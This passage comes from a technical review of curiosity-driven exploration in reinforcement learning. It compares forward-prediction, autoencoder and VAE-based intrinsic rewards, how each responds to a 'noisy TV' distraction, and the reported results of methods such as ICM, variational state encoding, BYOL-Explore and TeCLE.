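They proposed that good features should be compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail. Sufficient features contain everything important. Stable features do not change during training, so that the forward model has a fixed target. None of the four candidates clearly met all three requirements:

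| Features φ | What determines them | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | A network with fixed random weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Recovering the action, as in ICM | Yes | Maybe | No |
| VAE features | Reconstructing the image, with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No |

Burda's group compared all four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Mario. Pixels did badly in every game. VAE features did as well as random and inverse-dynamics features in some games and worse in others. Training with VAE features was somewhat unstable, so the group left them out of the remaining experiments.

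Across the 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in only 55%. The group attribute the strong performance of random features partly to their stability and partly to Atari's simple graphics, where even a random network preserves enough information. Inverse-dynamics features did have an advantage when the scenery changed. Training on Mario's first level helped with a later level in a different colour scheme only if the agent used them.

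Game scores measure exploration only indirectly, and they provide little information about the effect of noise. A curious agent can score well in Breakout, for instance, because each brick it hits makes the pattern less familiar and also earns points. Burda's group did not observe the noisy TV problem in any of the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

### The TV in the maze

Burda and colleagues used the nine-room maze for this, which curious agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features had learned to solve. The agent can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. They added a TV and gave the agent another action, which switches the TV to a random channel.

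The TV slowed learning with both kinds of features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training. The slowdown is unsurprising for random features, because a fixed random network has no mechanism for filtering out a TV. Inverse-dynamics features can leave out details that don't help identify the agent's action, but the remote control made the screen useful for this. Doing nothing and changing the channel both leave the agent where it is, so only the screen shows which one it did. Each observation contained four successive frames, so the encoder could in principle have recorded only that the picture changed, without recording what it showed. If training ever found that encoding, it did so too late to prevent the slowdown.

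Raileanu and Rocktäschel later also saw ICM's performance drop in a grid maze with a ball that changes to a random colour whenever the agent chooses a particular action. In 2025, Hou and colleagues tested the inverse-dynamics reward on Mountain Car, where a car moves in a valley, and added an action that freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. The share of possible states that the agent visited fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, the largest drop among seven methods.

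ICM also has trouble when the maze changes every episode, although this is not noise in the usual sense. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained it without any task reward, it got as far as the sixth room in a single fixed maze, but only the second when every episode had a new maze. In a related set of mazes with a task reward, the trained agent received an average curiosity reward of 0.0055 for opening a door and 0.0056 for moving forward, so the curiosity reward did not favor opening doors.

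### VAE features and the random content they keep

To get VAE features, the large-scale study trains a VAE on images the agent has collected and sets φ(o) to the mean μ of the code's distribution for observation o. The reward is still the forward model's error. The VAE's reconstruction loss determines what the code contains but is not part of the reward, so this method differs from a reconstruction reward even though both use an autoencoder.

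In the worked example, a linear autoencoder with seven code numbers reconstructed the TV's eight pictures with zero error. If the code preserves distances, as PCA's does, the eight codes vary as much as the pictures did. The forward model can only predict their average, so its error settles at 0.875, as it did for pixels. The agent therefore still earns as much for watching the TV as it would without the autoencoder.

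With three code numbers, the forward error in the code is 3/8, or 0.375, and the reconstruction error is 0.5, which again add up to 0.875. For any entirely unpredictable observation, the two errors add up to the total variance, because the forward error equals the variance the code keeps and the reconstruction error equals the variance it loses. On static with 1,000 pixels and 32 code numbers, the forward prediction reward is 32 and the reconstruction reward is 968.

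A short code protects forward prediction well against static because most of the static never gets into the features, but it doesn't protect against random pictures that it represents well. A larger code makes the forward reward more vulnerable to noise and the reconstruction reward less vulnerable.

In a VAE, the reward from random content does not depend directly on the content's size in the image. The KL penalty pushes codes toward the scale of the prior, and at the optimum each code number has a total variance of 1, which is the spread of the means across images plus the width σ² around each mean. If a number encodes something random precisely, σ² is small and nearly all of that variance is in the means, which the forward model has to predict. Each such number adds almost 1 to the reward. A large TV and a small blinking light therefore add the same reward per code number, provided that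 both reduce the reconstruction loss enough to be encoded.

A TV picture that changes regardless of the agent's action does not help an inverse model infer that action, but a VAE's decoder needs it to rebuild the image. VAE features should therefore be more vulnerable than inverse-dynamics features to a TV that runs by itself. Burda and colleagues mention that VAE features may still contain irrelevant details such as noise, but they had dropped the VAE by the time they built the TV maze, so they did not measure this vulnerability.

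### Freezing the encoder

Instability may also have contributed to the VAE's poor results in 2018. The code for a given image changes as the VAE trains, so the forward model starts making errors again on transitions it had already learned. The agent is then rewarded for returning to places it knows well. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but the encoder must first be trained on a representative set of images. Burda's group doubted that such a set could be collected in most games, because an agent that acts at random sees little beyond the opening scenes.

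Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, chose Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena with tasks modelled on tests of animal cognition. Because the agent can be placed anywhere in the arena, they could collect 60,000 images from random positions. They used these images to train a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL penalty by a factor β greater than 1, with β = 10 and a code of 32 numbers. They then froze the encoder. The reward remained a forward prediction error, the distance between the predicted and the actual code.

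Their tasks were detours in X-shaped mazes, where the agent may have to move away from food that it can see through a transparent wall. All agents first learned to walk and turn without a curiosity reward, then trained on the mazes for 2.5 million steps with a small one. They then faced a test set with types of obstacle that neither the agents nor the VAE had seen.

| Features | Training tasks solved | Test tasks solved |
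|---|---|---|
| Frozen β-VAE | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| Inverse dynamics | 87.1% | 38.2% |
| Random | 55.9% | 29.1% |

The frozen encoder also needed about 23% fewer training steps than inverse-dynamics features, and its results varied less between runs. Random features came last, although they had done well on Atari. This fits Burda's suggestion that they are good enough only for simple images.

This comparison did not include a VAE that keeps training, so it cannot isolate the effect of freezing. In Breakout, Lehuger and Crosby compared a frozen VAE with one that kept training. The VAE that kept training produced a volatile reward and an unstable score, while the frozen one scored higher than all the other feature types. The frozen VAE's reward over time resembled that of random features, which are also fixed, so Lehuger and Crosby infer that its higher score came from the information its features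 encode. The comparison favoured the frozen VAE because its training images came from an agent that already played well, and because memory limits forced the competing VAE to learn from fewer parallel games than in the 2018 study.

Neither environment contained a noisy TV. Freezing the encoder removes the errors that come from a changing code, but it does not make random pictures predictable. If the training images include the TV, the frozen code will represent its pictures and the forward error will persist. If the TV is not in the training images, the encoder still assigns a code to each picture, and the forward model can predict those codes only if they happen to be similar.

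### Prediction without a decoder or an inverse model

Later systems learned the features from forward prediction itself. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trains an encoder and a memory network to predict the features of observations up to eight or ten steps ahead. The target features come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the original's. Training never adjusts the copy directly to make the prediction easier, and in practice the features do not collapse to a constant. The same prediction loss trains the features and provides the curiosity reward.

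With the task reward added, a version of BYOL-Explore exceeded human scores on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. It also did well on five of eight difficult 3D tasks, most of which ICM could not score on at all. When Guo and colleagues replaced the moving targets with fixed random features, performance fell sharply. Random features had seemed nearly as good as learned ones across the 48 games tested in 2018, but these ten games were chosen for their difficulty.

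BYOL-Explore has no component for separating noise from novelty. The BYOL-Explore paper limits its claim to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics" and leaves highly random environments, such as the dungeon game NetHack, to future work.

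## Autoencoder loss as the reward: variational state encoding and its successors

The agents with VAE features in the 2018 study still received the forward model's error as their reward. *Variational State Encoding as Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Klissarov, Islam and colleagues, 2019) removed the forward model and used part of the VAE's loss as the reward. Later systems have used other parts of an autoencoder's loss, or all of it. Without a forward model, an agent can't earn reward by mispredicting random outcomes, but some of these rewards still favour random observations for a different reason.

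### How variational state encoding works

The agent trains a VAE on the states it visits, and for each new state s it receives the latent KL reward:

r = KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z))

The prior p(z) is a fixed Gaussian, as is usual for a VAE, and the agent adds the weighted curiosity reward to the task reward. After every N steps, the agent updates its policy, trains the VAE on the states from those steps, discards those states and collects new ones.

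Klissarov's group based its reward on Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi defined as the KL divergence between an observer's beliefs after and before an observation. The group replaced beliefs about the world with the VAE's code and describes its reward as an approximation to Bayesian surprise. However, the replacement changes how the reward behaves over time. A Bayesian observer starts from its updated beliefs next time, so repeated evidence changes them less and less, whereas the VAE's prior stays fixed however often the agent visits a state.

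### The cost of coding a state

The latent KL reward measures how much information the code uses to tell the decoder which state it is looking at. An ideal case gives an exact value. Suppose each state has its own region of the code, with no overlaps, and the codes of all the training states together fill the prior exactly. If state s makes up a share p(s) of the training data, then in its region the prior equals p(s) times q(z|s). The ratio inside the KL divergence is therefore 1/p(s), and

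KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z)) = −log p(s)

The reward is 1 bit for a state that makes up half of all frames and 6.6 bits for one that makes up a hundredth of them, even if the decoder reconstructs both perfectly.

In this ideal case the reward resembles a count-based bonus, because it is higher in rare states than in common ones. But it depends on a state's share of the data, not its number of visits, so an agent that divides its time equally among eight states earns 3 bits in each, however long it continues.

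In a real VAE, the reward for a state can even rise with training. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the KL, and so the reward, is zero for every state, and it grows only as the encoder learns to distinguish states. The loss does not determine the encoder's output for a state unlike anything in the training data, so the reward for a first visit may be large or very small.

The same formula predicts that a noisy TV will attract the agent. Suppose the agent spends half its time facing a blank wall and half facing a TV that shows eight pictures at random. The reward is 1 bit per frame for the wall and 4 bits per frame for the TV, because each picture makes up a sixteenth of the frames. The reconstruction error would be 0 for both if the code were large enough.

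Static has a less predictable effect, because it depends on v, the variance of the noise that the VAE's decoder assumes in each pixel. In a linear VAE, a direction with variance λ enters the code only if λ exceeds v, and it then adds ½ log(λ/v) nats to the latent KL reward on average. For static with variance 1 per pixel, the code carries no information when v = 1, so the reward is 0. When v = 0.1, each code number adds about 1.15 nats, and a code of 32 numbers gives the agent a reward of about 37 nats per frame.

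### Mazes, randomness and simulated robots

Klissarov's group tested the reward in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. The agent sees only part of the grid and receives a task reward only at the goal. The tasks were a chain of three rooms, a chain of four rooms, and DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The comparison included ICM and plain A2C, a standard policy-training algorithm used here without a curiosity reward.

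Both curious agents clearly outperformed A2C, and the VAE agent did better than ICM in the four-room maze and DoorKey. The KL was highest in hallways, within sight of a door, and near the goal. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that surprising states may coincide with useful ones in these mazes. Under the ideal formula, the likely reason is that doors and goals appear in fewer frames than bare walls and floors. If the rare objects were decorations, the reward would lead the agent to those instead.

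They then repeated a maze task at four levels of randomness. ICM's performance fell as the randomness increased, while the VAE agent's stayed about the same. They attribute the difference to the VAE agent not having to predict the consequences of its actions.

However, the paper does not specify what was randomised. If the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, the forward model would make more errors, but every image would still be familiar to the VAE. This would be an advantage over ICM. Random content in the images would be a much harder test, because the latent KL reward increases with the number of pictures the code has to distinguish. The experiment therefore does not establish that the VAE agent would resist a noisy TV.

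The results on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, were mixed. These tasks give frequent rewards for moving forward. Compared with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, the VAE reward doubled the final score on HalfCheetah and improved it on Hopper, but lowered it on Walker2d. Klissarov's group point out that the walker, unlike the cheetah, has to learn a gait while trying not to fall. A reward for rare states might make this harder, since falling postures are rare for an agent that usually stays upright.

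A later test suggests the reward is also unreliable from run to run. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) trained A2C with the latent KL reward three times on DoorKey, a task that plain A2C failed to learn. One agent reached average task rewards of 0.6 to 0.8, another reached 0.2 to 0.4, and the third stayed near zero.

### Using the whole VAE loss

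In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the agent and changed its reward from the KL term to the whole VAE loss, which includes the reconstruction term. They report better results with the whole loss but give no figures for the KL term alone.

A plausible reason for the improvement is that an encoder may place an unfamiliar state close to the prior, where the KL divergence is small. The reconstruction term will still be large if the decoder then produces the wrong image.

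The whole loss is an upper bound on −log p(s), the surprisal of the state under the VAE's model of everything the agent sees. The forward prediction reward also comes from a surprisal, but one conditioned on the previous observation and the action. Because the VAE loss ignores both, its average cannot fall below the entropy of the observations. An agent watching a TV with eight equally likely pictures would therefore receive at least 3 bits of reward per frame on average, even after the decoder had learned to reproduce every picture perfectly.

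Massari and colleagues ran each agent ten times on three MiniGrid tasks. They measured time to success as the number of frames until the agent's average task reward over eight episodes first reached the maximum. A run that never reached it counted as 10 million frames. The table gives the average times, along with those of a third agent, whose reward is based on empowerment.

| Task | A2C | A2C with VAE loss | A2C with empowerment reward |
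|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms (MultiRoom) | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the three-room maze, the VAE loss made learning about twenty times faster, though the exact ratio depends on counting failed runs as 10 million frames. The difference on DoorKey was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), and became so (p = 0.021) only after Massari's group removed the third run, in which A2C and the empowerment agent had both failed. The VAE loss brought no significant gain on KeyCorridor, which plain A2C already solved in about 250,000 frames, leaving little for a curiosity reward to improve.

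These tests contained little visual noise. Massari's group also removed all colour information from the observations, so their VAE would not have registered the random colour changes of a ball like the one that misled ICM in another grid maze.

### Turning the autoencoder into a predictor

To build the empowerment agent, Massari's group first changed the decoder's target. The original VAE encodes s_t and reconstructs s_t. The new network still encodes s_t but has to produce s_{t+1}:

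L_pred = E_{z∼q(z|s_t)}[−log p(s_{t+1}|z)] + KL(q(z|s_t) ‖ p(z))

The only difference from the VAE loss is that s_{t+1} replaces s_t inside the logarithm, which turns the autoencoder into a predictor. On the TV with eight pictures, the VAE uses 3 bits to encode the current picture, and its decoder can then draw it exactly. The next picture doesn't depend on the current one, so the predictor does best to encode nothing, and its KL term falls to 0. Its decoder can then only draw the average of all eight pictures, so the squared error is again 0.875. The TV's randomness still adds to the loss, but through the decoder's error instead of the KL term.

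Massari's group combined this loss with that of another predictor, which also receives the action a_t. The reward is the loss without the action minus the loss with it. This difference is large where knowing the action helps to predict the next state, so it roughly measures empowerment, the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over what it will observe. On a TV that runs by itself, both predictors do equally badly and the reward is close to 0.

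The empowerment agent was slower than the VAE-loss agent in the three-room maze but significantly faster on KeyCorridor. Because the empowerment agent's reward was a difference between two losses, these results are not a direct comparison of reconstruction error and prediction error.

### A separate policy that looks for high loss

Many agents that learn from camera images already contain an autoencoder, which compresses the images for the policy. *Making Curiosity Explicit in Vision-based RL* (Aljalbout, Ulmer and Triebel, 2021) uses the loss of such an autoencoder as a curiosity reward. The autoencoder is not variational, and its loss combines reconstruction error with penalties on large codes and large decoder weights.

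Their method, the representation-curious actor-critic, trains two policies. The task policy receives only the task reward, and the curious policy receives only the autoencoder loss. At each step, the agent follows the curious policy with probability 0.2 and the task policy otherwise. All the experience goes into one memory, from which both policies and the autoencoder learn. Sharing the memory requires a training algorithm that can learn from actions another policy chose. The agent computes the curiosity reward when it draws experience from the memory, so the reward reflects the autoencoder's current loss.

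Separating the policies mattered because, in early experiments, a single policy that received the sum of the two rewards sometimes did worse than an agent without curiosity.

The final method outperformed the same agent without the curious policy on all six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The gains were clearest on two hard tasks, where the original agent made no visible progress. On two easier tasks, the curious agent approached the maximum reward, while the original agent levelled off at about 80% of it.

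In a longer version of the work, *Seeking Visual Discomfort* (2021), Aljalbout, Ulmer and Triebel checked whether the curious policy finds images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The autoencoder's loss was about a hundred times higher along the curious policy's path than along the paths of a random policy or the task policy. The approach also worked with a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to match altered versions of the same image and needs no decoder.

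They did not compare it with standard exploration methods because they regard improving the image representation as a different goal. The experiments therefore do not show whether reconstruction error explores better than forward prediction error. The standard tasks also have no noisy TV, which would have produced high but less useful losses.

### Reconstructing object masks

Another way to keep irrelevant detail out of the reward is to remove it from the reconstruction target. In concept-driven exploration (*CDE*; Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the target for a robot with a wrist camera is a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the object the robot needs. A language model reads the task description and names the object, such as the handle of a microwave door, and a vision-language model then produces the mask. The robot's network encodes the camera image and reconstructs the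 mask from the code. The reconstruction error, capped at 1 and multiplied by a weight, is the curiosity reward.

This differs from ordinary reconstruction because the target comes from another model and contains much less than the input. A TV in the background is not part of the mask, so the network does not have to encode its pictures. However, the agent needs to know in advance which object matters, and the reward gives it no reason to investigate anything else.

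Mao and colleagues tested the reward's contribution by removing it. On five simulated manipulation tasks, the full system succeeded in 88% of attempts on average, compared with 44% for a version that still trained on the masks but received no curiosity reward. On a simple cabinet task, however, success was 90% with the reward and 99% without it, and Mao's group suggest that easy tasks may not need the extra exploration. A policy trained in simulation also lifted an object with a real robot arm in eight of ten attempts.

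The method tolerated poor masks well. When Mao's group flipped mask pixels at random until only 25% of the mask was accurate, the agent still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task. Random flips affect every image at the same rate, so they should add a similar amount to the reward everywhere, as uniform sensor noise would.

On a task with a stove knob, the real vision-language model's masks hardly overlapped the true object, with an average overlap score of 0.007 out of 1. The agent still outperformed the baselines on that task, so its advantage probably did not come from an accurate representation of the knob.

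### When an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images well

Reconstruction error can guide exploration only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar observations less accurately than familiar ones. Researchers who use autoencoders to detect faults and other anomalies rely on the same assumption and have found many exceptions.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data with zero error. If all the training points lie close to the origin on the line where two coordinates are equal, one code number is enough to describe any position on that line. The autoencoder will then reconstruct (1000, 1000) as perfectly as (1, 1), because the code covers the whole line, not only the part with data. Networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, can behave in the same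 way because, far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear.

They also found the problem in an autoencoder trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. By searching its two-number code, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Such failures appeared only with some choices of digits and some random starting weights, and they could vanish after one round of training and return after the next. An autoencoder may therefore seem to work well until it is given an input that triggers the failure.

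The full VAE loss, which includes the KL term, should help detect some of these cases. If an image is far outside the training data but is reconstructed perfectly, its code may still be far from the prior. One dimension of the code with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 adds 50 nats to the KL term. An image that blends two familiar kinds is harder to detect, because its code may lie between theirs and close to the prior. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances in the code are a reliable remedy.

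They had to search for their examples, but autoencoders can also reconstruct unfamiliar images that nobody chose for being easy. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 reconstructs the digit 1 well, although its training data contained no 1s.

Their results on photographs are more worrying for curiosity rewards. A VAE trained only on sharp images reconstructed strongly blurred ones better, at 37.0 decibels compared with 27.6 for sharp images, so its squared error was nearly nine times smaller on the unfamiliar blurred images. Blurred images contain less detail, which makes them easier to compress. An agent rewarded with this VAE's reconstruction error would receive less for entering a foggy room for the first time than for staying in a clear one it already knows.

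An ordinary autoencoder in the same test reconstructed sharp and blurred images almost equally well, at about 63 decibels for each, so its error could barely be used to tell them apart.

This weakness makes a curious agent overlook new places, though it does not draw the agent to the wrong ones. Further training will not fix the problem, since the error in the new places is already low.

High reconstruction error is still a useful sign of unfamiliarity on average. Detection studies usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, where 0.5 is chance. When Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, reconstruction error achieved an AUROC of 0.866. Increasing the code from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893.

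In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) use reconstruction error to steer a robot planner away from unfamiliar states, which a curious agent would seek. The planner simulates many sequences of actions with a world model, whose predictions become unreliable when they stray from its training data. They trained a VAE on the same data and penalized each plan by the VAE's reconstruction error on the simulated states.

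The plans ended closer to the goal in all three simulated environments. The average distance fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for pushing small particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for moving a rope, and from 9.228 to 5.372 for moving a cloth. This is encouraging because a planner that seeks low error is especially likely to reach unfamiliar states that the VAE reconstructs well. But each average covers only five scenes, and the results use the best weight on the error for each environment. With half that weight, the particle task went worse than with no VAE.

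In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared reconstruction error with a form of prediction error. They trained detectors on normal flights of a simulated lunar lander and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise, a stuck engine and altered physics. The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.705 and was not the best detector for any fault. A detector based on forward models averaged 0.874 and was the best of the eight detectors for delayed observations and for all three changes to the physics.

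Delayed observations resemble the slide projector's button, because each state is familiar and only appears at the wrong point in the sequence. Even the forward models scored only 0.697 on this fault.

The comparison is limited evidence about curiosity. The lander's state consists of eight numbers, not an image, and the detectors did not keep learning, as a curious agent's models do. Unlike ICM, the forward models also drew several possible next states, and Mittag and colleagues measured the distance to the closest one, which gave these models an advantage by reducing the error when several outcomes are possible.

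## Reconstructing the next state from an action-conditioned code: the TeCLE experiments

Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward related to variational state encoding on a noisy TV, although Klissarov's group had not run this test on variational state encoding itself. Kim and Kim's method, TeCLE, learns features with an inverse model, as ICM does, but rewards the agent for the reconstruction error of the next observation's features instead of a forward prediction error. In several MiniGrid tasks with a noisy TV, TeCLE learned and ICM did not. This comparison is hard to interpret because TeCLE also adds random noise to the code whenever it computes the reward, and this noise may account for part of the result.

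### How TeCLE computes the reward

After action a_t, an embedding network φ turns o_{t+1} into features. It learns from an inverse loss, as in ICM, and from no other.

A conditional VAE then processes the features. This is a VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive an extra input, the condition, so the code does not need to carry that information. In TeCLE the condition is the action. The encoder receives φ(o_{t+1}) and a_t, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each code number. TeCLE draws the code as

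z = μ + εσ

where ε is random noise. The decoder receives z and a_t and produces a copy of the features, φ̂(o_{t+1}). The reward is the distance between the copy and the original, without squaring:

r = ‖φ̂(o_{t+1}) − φ(o_{t+1})‖

TeCLE trains the conditional VAE on a reconstruction loss plus a KL penalty, but leaves the KL penalty out of the curiosity reward. It collects experience in short stretches called rollouts, which are 128 steps long in MiniGrid, and normalises the curiosity rewards within each rollout. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the policy on these rewards together with the task reward.

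Unlike ICM's forward model, TeCLE's encoder receives φ(o_{t+1}) itself, and neither the encoder nor the decoder receives φ(o_t). The action is therefore the conditional VAE's only input about how the agent reached o_{t+1}. MiniGrid has seven actions, so the action can supply at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, of information about the next observation, and the code has to carry the rest. This makes TeCLE's model much closer to an ordinary autoencoder than to a model of the environment's dynamics, even though it is conditioned on the action.

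This difference should help on the TV with eight random pictures, where TeCLE's reward can fall close to zero, apart from the effect of the injected noise. But it also makes TeCLE likely to miss new transitions between familiar images. Pressing the slide projector's button for the first time may still produce an error, because the decoder has never received that action as input. Once the agent has pressed the button in front of other pictures, however, an unexpected jump from the third picture to the seventh produces no error, because the model's input does not include the previous picture.

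### Two other ways to use a code inferred from the outcome

Before TeCLE, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020) had built a curious agent with a conditional VAE in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their model is conditioned on both the current state and the action, so the code only has to carry the information about the next state that those two don't determine. Their reward is an upper bound on the surprisal −log p(s′|s, a), and it includes a KL term that compares the code's distribution after the next state is observed with its distribution beforehand.

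The KL term makes a large difference on random content. In one test, Bai and colleagues trained their model on a sequence of handwritten digits in which a 1 is followed by any digit from 2 to 9 with equal chance. The trained model generated all eight digits in clear and varied handwriting, while an ensemble of ordinary networks produced blurred mixtures. But identifying which of the eight digits appeared still takes 3 bits, so the surprisal never falls below that. Bai and colleagues note that their reward is high where the dynamics are random. TeCLE leaves the KL term out of its reward, so it does not reward noise in this particular way.

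*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) takes a middle course. Its example is a bet on a hidden die. An agent that bets on six and loses can infer that the die showed one to five, which fully explains the loss to anyone who knows the game. The reward depends on how well the agent can explain the outcome once it has inferred the chance event, so it should fade for a familiar dice game but not for a game with unknown rules. TeCLE's reward can fade in both games, because its code can hold the whole outcome, including the result of rules the agent has never learned.

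### Coloured noise and the parameter β

An ordinary VAE draws ε independently from a normal distribution at every step. TeCLE instead generates a series of noise values for each rollout, with a chosen amount of correlation between steps. This series is a sum of waves, and the power of the waves at frequency f is proportional to f^(−β).

With β = 0 (white noise, the usual choice), all frequencies are equally strong and successive values are independent. With β = 1 (pink noise) or β = 2 (red noise), slow waves dominate and neighbouring values are similar. With β = −1 (blue noise), fast waves dominate and a high value tends to precede a low one. The calculated correlation between neighbouring values in a 128-step series is about 0.96 for red noise and −0.4 for blue. TeCLE generates the series with a software package whose code, *colorednoise.py*, scales every series to unit variance, so β controls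 the order of large and small values but hardly changes their typical size.

The idea comes from research on random actions. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* compared different colours of noise in the actions of simulated robots, and *Colored Noise in PPO*, by Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, did the same for PPO. Correlated noise is useful there because a robot pushed at random in the same direction for many steps travels farther than one that shakes back and forth. Oh and colleagues illustrate TeCLE's noise with similar random walks, but their noise changes the reward and is not added to the agent's actions.

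The TeCLE paper hypothesizes that blue noise would make the reward fluctuate, making the agent less sensitive to novelty and so less likely to be distracted by a noisy TV. It also hypothesizes that red noise would give larger and steadier rewards in new states and suit tasks with sparse rewards.

### MiniGrid with and without a noisy TV

Oh's group created the noisy TV by adding noise to the environment whenever the agent chose the action "done". They followed the design of Raileanu and Rocktäschel, in which a ball takes on a random colour. If they used a similar ball, the TV had only a few different pictures, which is a more favourable case for reconstruction than static would be.

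The TeCLE experiments covered five values of β on ten MiniGrid tasks, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives the normalised average return (higher is better) for the six tasks where the results varied most. The last row averages all ten tasks.

| Task | Blue, with TV | Blue, no TV | White, with TV | White, no TV | Red, with TV | Red, no TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | .697 | .647 | .379 | .839 | .565 | .771 |
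| DoorKey 16×16 | .311 | .209 | .048 | .041 | .200 | .286 |
| DynamicObstacles 8×8 | .536 | .730 | .929 | .300 | .947 | .877 |
| DynamicObstacles 16×16 | .631 | .819 | .959 | .807 | .968 | .897 |
| LavaCrossing S11N5 | .000 | .485 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .430 |
| KeyCorridor S3R3 | .000 | .079 | .000 | .524 | .000 | .087 |
| Mean of ten tasks | .577 | .661 | .591 | .609 | .629 | .697 |

Oh's group conclude that blue noise improves exploration when there is a noisy TV. The results on the two DoorKey tasks fit this conclusion, but blue noise did much worse than white noise in both DynamicObstacles tasks, where the agent has to avoid moving balls. Averaged over all ten tasks with the TV, blue noise scored slightly below white noise. Adding the TV also lowered the blue-noise agent's score by .08 on average, compared with .02 for the white-noise agent.

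The TV also hurt TeCLE's performance. In LavaCrossing S11N5, TeCLE scored .719 with pink noise when there was no TV, but zero at every value of β when there was one. In KeyCorridor, its best score was .524 without the TV and no higher than .001 with it.

With only three seeds, a single run can change a score considerably. The white-noise agent's score in DynamicObstacles 8×8 rose from .300 to .929 when the TV was added, and there is no obvious reason for a distraction to triple it. One successful run and two failures would produce a score of about .3. The gap between blue and white noise in DoorKey 8×8 with the TV is also about .3, so one lucky or unlucky run could explain it.

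### The comparison with PPO, ICM and RND

In the main comparison, Oh's group tested TeCLE with red and blue noise against three baselines: PPO without a curiosity reward, ICM, and random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in imitating a fixed random network. Only TeCLE learned the task in DoorKey 8×8 with the noisy TV. The group attributes the baselines' failure to the TV.

That explanation cannot apply to plain PPO, which has no curiosity reward for the TV to trigger. PPO presumably failed because it rarely found the key and the door. ICM's failure is weak evidence for it, because ICM did not learn DoorKey 8×8 without the TV either. Only RND learned the task without the TV and failed with it, as a trapped agent would. TeCLE's success with the TV therefore shows that it explored better than the others in this maze, but only part of its lead can be due to resisting noise.

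TeCLE's exploration advantage also appeared without the noisy TV. In DoorKey 16×16, maps of the agents' visits over 200,000 frames show that only TeCLE, of the four methods, got through the door. In a large empty room, the agent with red noise spread out widely, while the agent with blue noise stayed in a smaller area. Red noise might have this effect by raising or lowering the reward for many steps in a row, so that training strengthens or weakens whole stretches of behaviour at random.

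### Atari with sticky actions

The Atari tests used a different kind of randomness, sticky actions. At each step, the game repeated the previous action instead of the agent's new choice with probability 0.25. TeCLE outscored the baselines in Space Invaders and Enduro, although all the methods except RND coped with the randomness there. In Bank Heist and Solaris, where rewards are sparser, only TeCLE made progress.

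Reconstruction should have an advantage here, because a repeated action causes errors in a forward model's predictions but usually leads to a familiar screen. Klissarov's group saw a similar advantage over ICM in their randomised maze. But plain PPO also failed in Bank Heist and Solaris, so the lack of any exploration reward is enough to explain at least one of the failures.

The results for different noise colours do not follow a clear pattern. In Enduro, TeCLE learned with β at −1, 0 and 2, but failed at 0.5 and 1. In Solaris, pink noise (β = 1) did best. If correlation over time controlled robustness, performance should change more smoothly with β.

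Oh's group also tested TeCLE on games known to be hard to explore. They report that it did better than the baselines in most of them, but they are inconsistent about the exceptions. They write in one sentence that both ICM and RND beat TeCLE in Skiing and Zaxxon, and in another that RND beat it only in Montezuma's Revenge.

In a further test, the agents trained on curiosity alone, without the task reward. TeCLE was the only method to learn in Space Invaders and Bank Heist, and in Bank Heist it scored about as well as it had with the task reward. A curiosity reward that stays large at every step could produce this result without measuring novelty, because the experiments ended an episode when the agent lost a life, so an agent could collect more reward by staying alive. Burda and colleagues had taken care to avoid this effect.

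### What the injected noise does to the reward

An appendix to the TeCLE paper compares the size of the curiosity rewards when DoorKey includes the noisy TV. The baselines' rewards were close to zero, while TeCLE's remained fairly large. Oh's group explain that TeCLE injects noise into every reconstruction, which keeps the reward large however well the agent has explored. They believe this prevents the agent from getting trapped.

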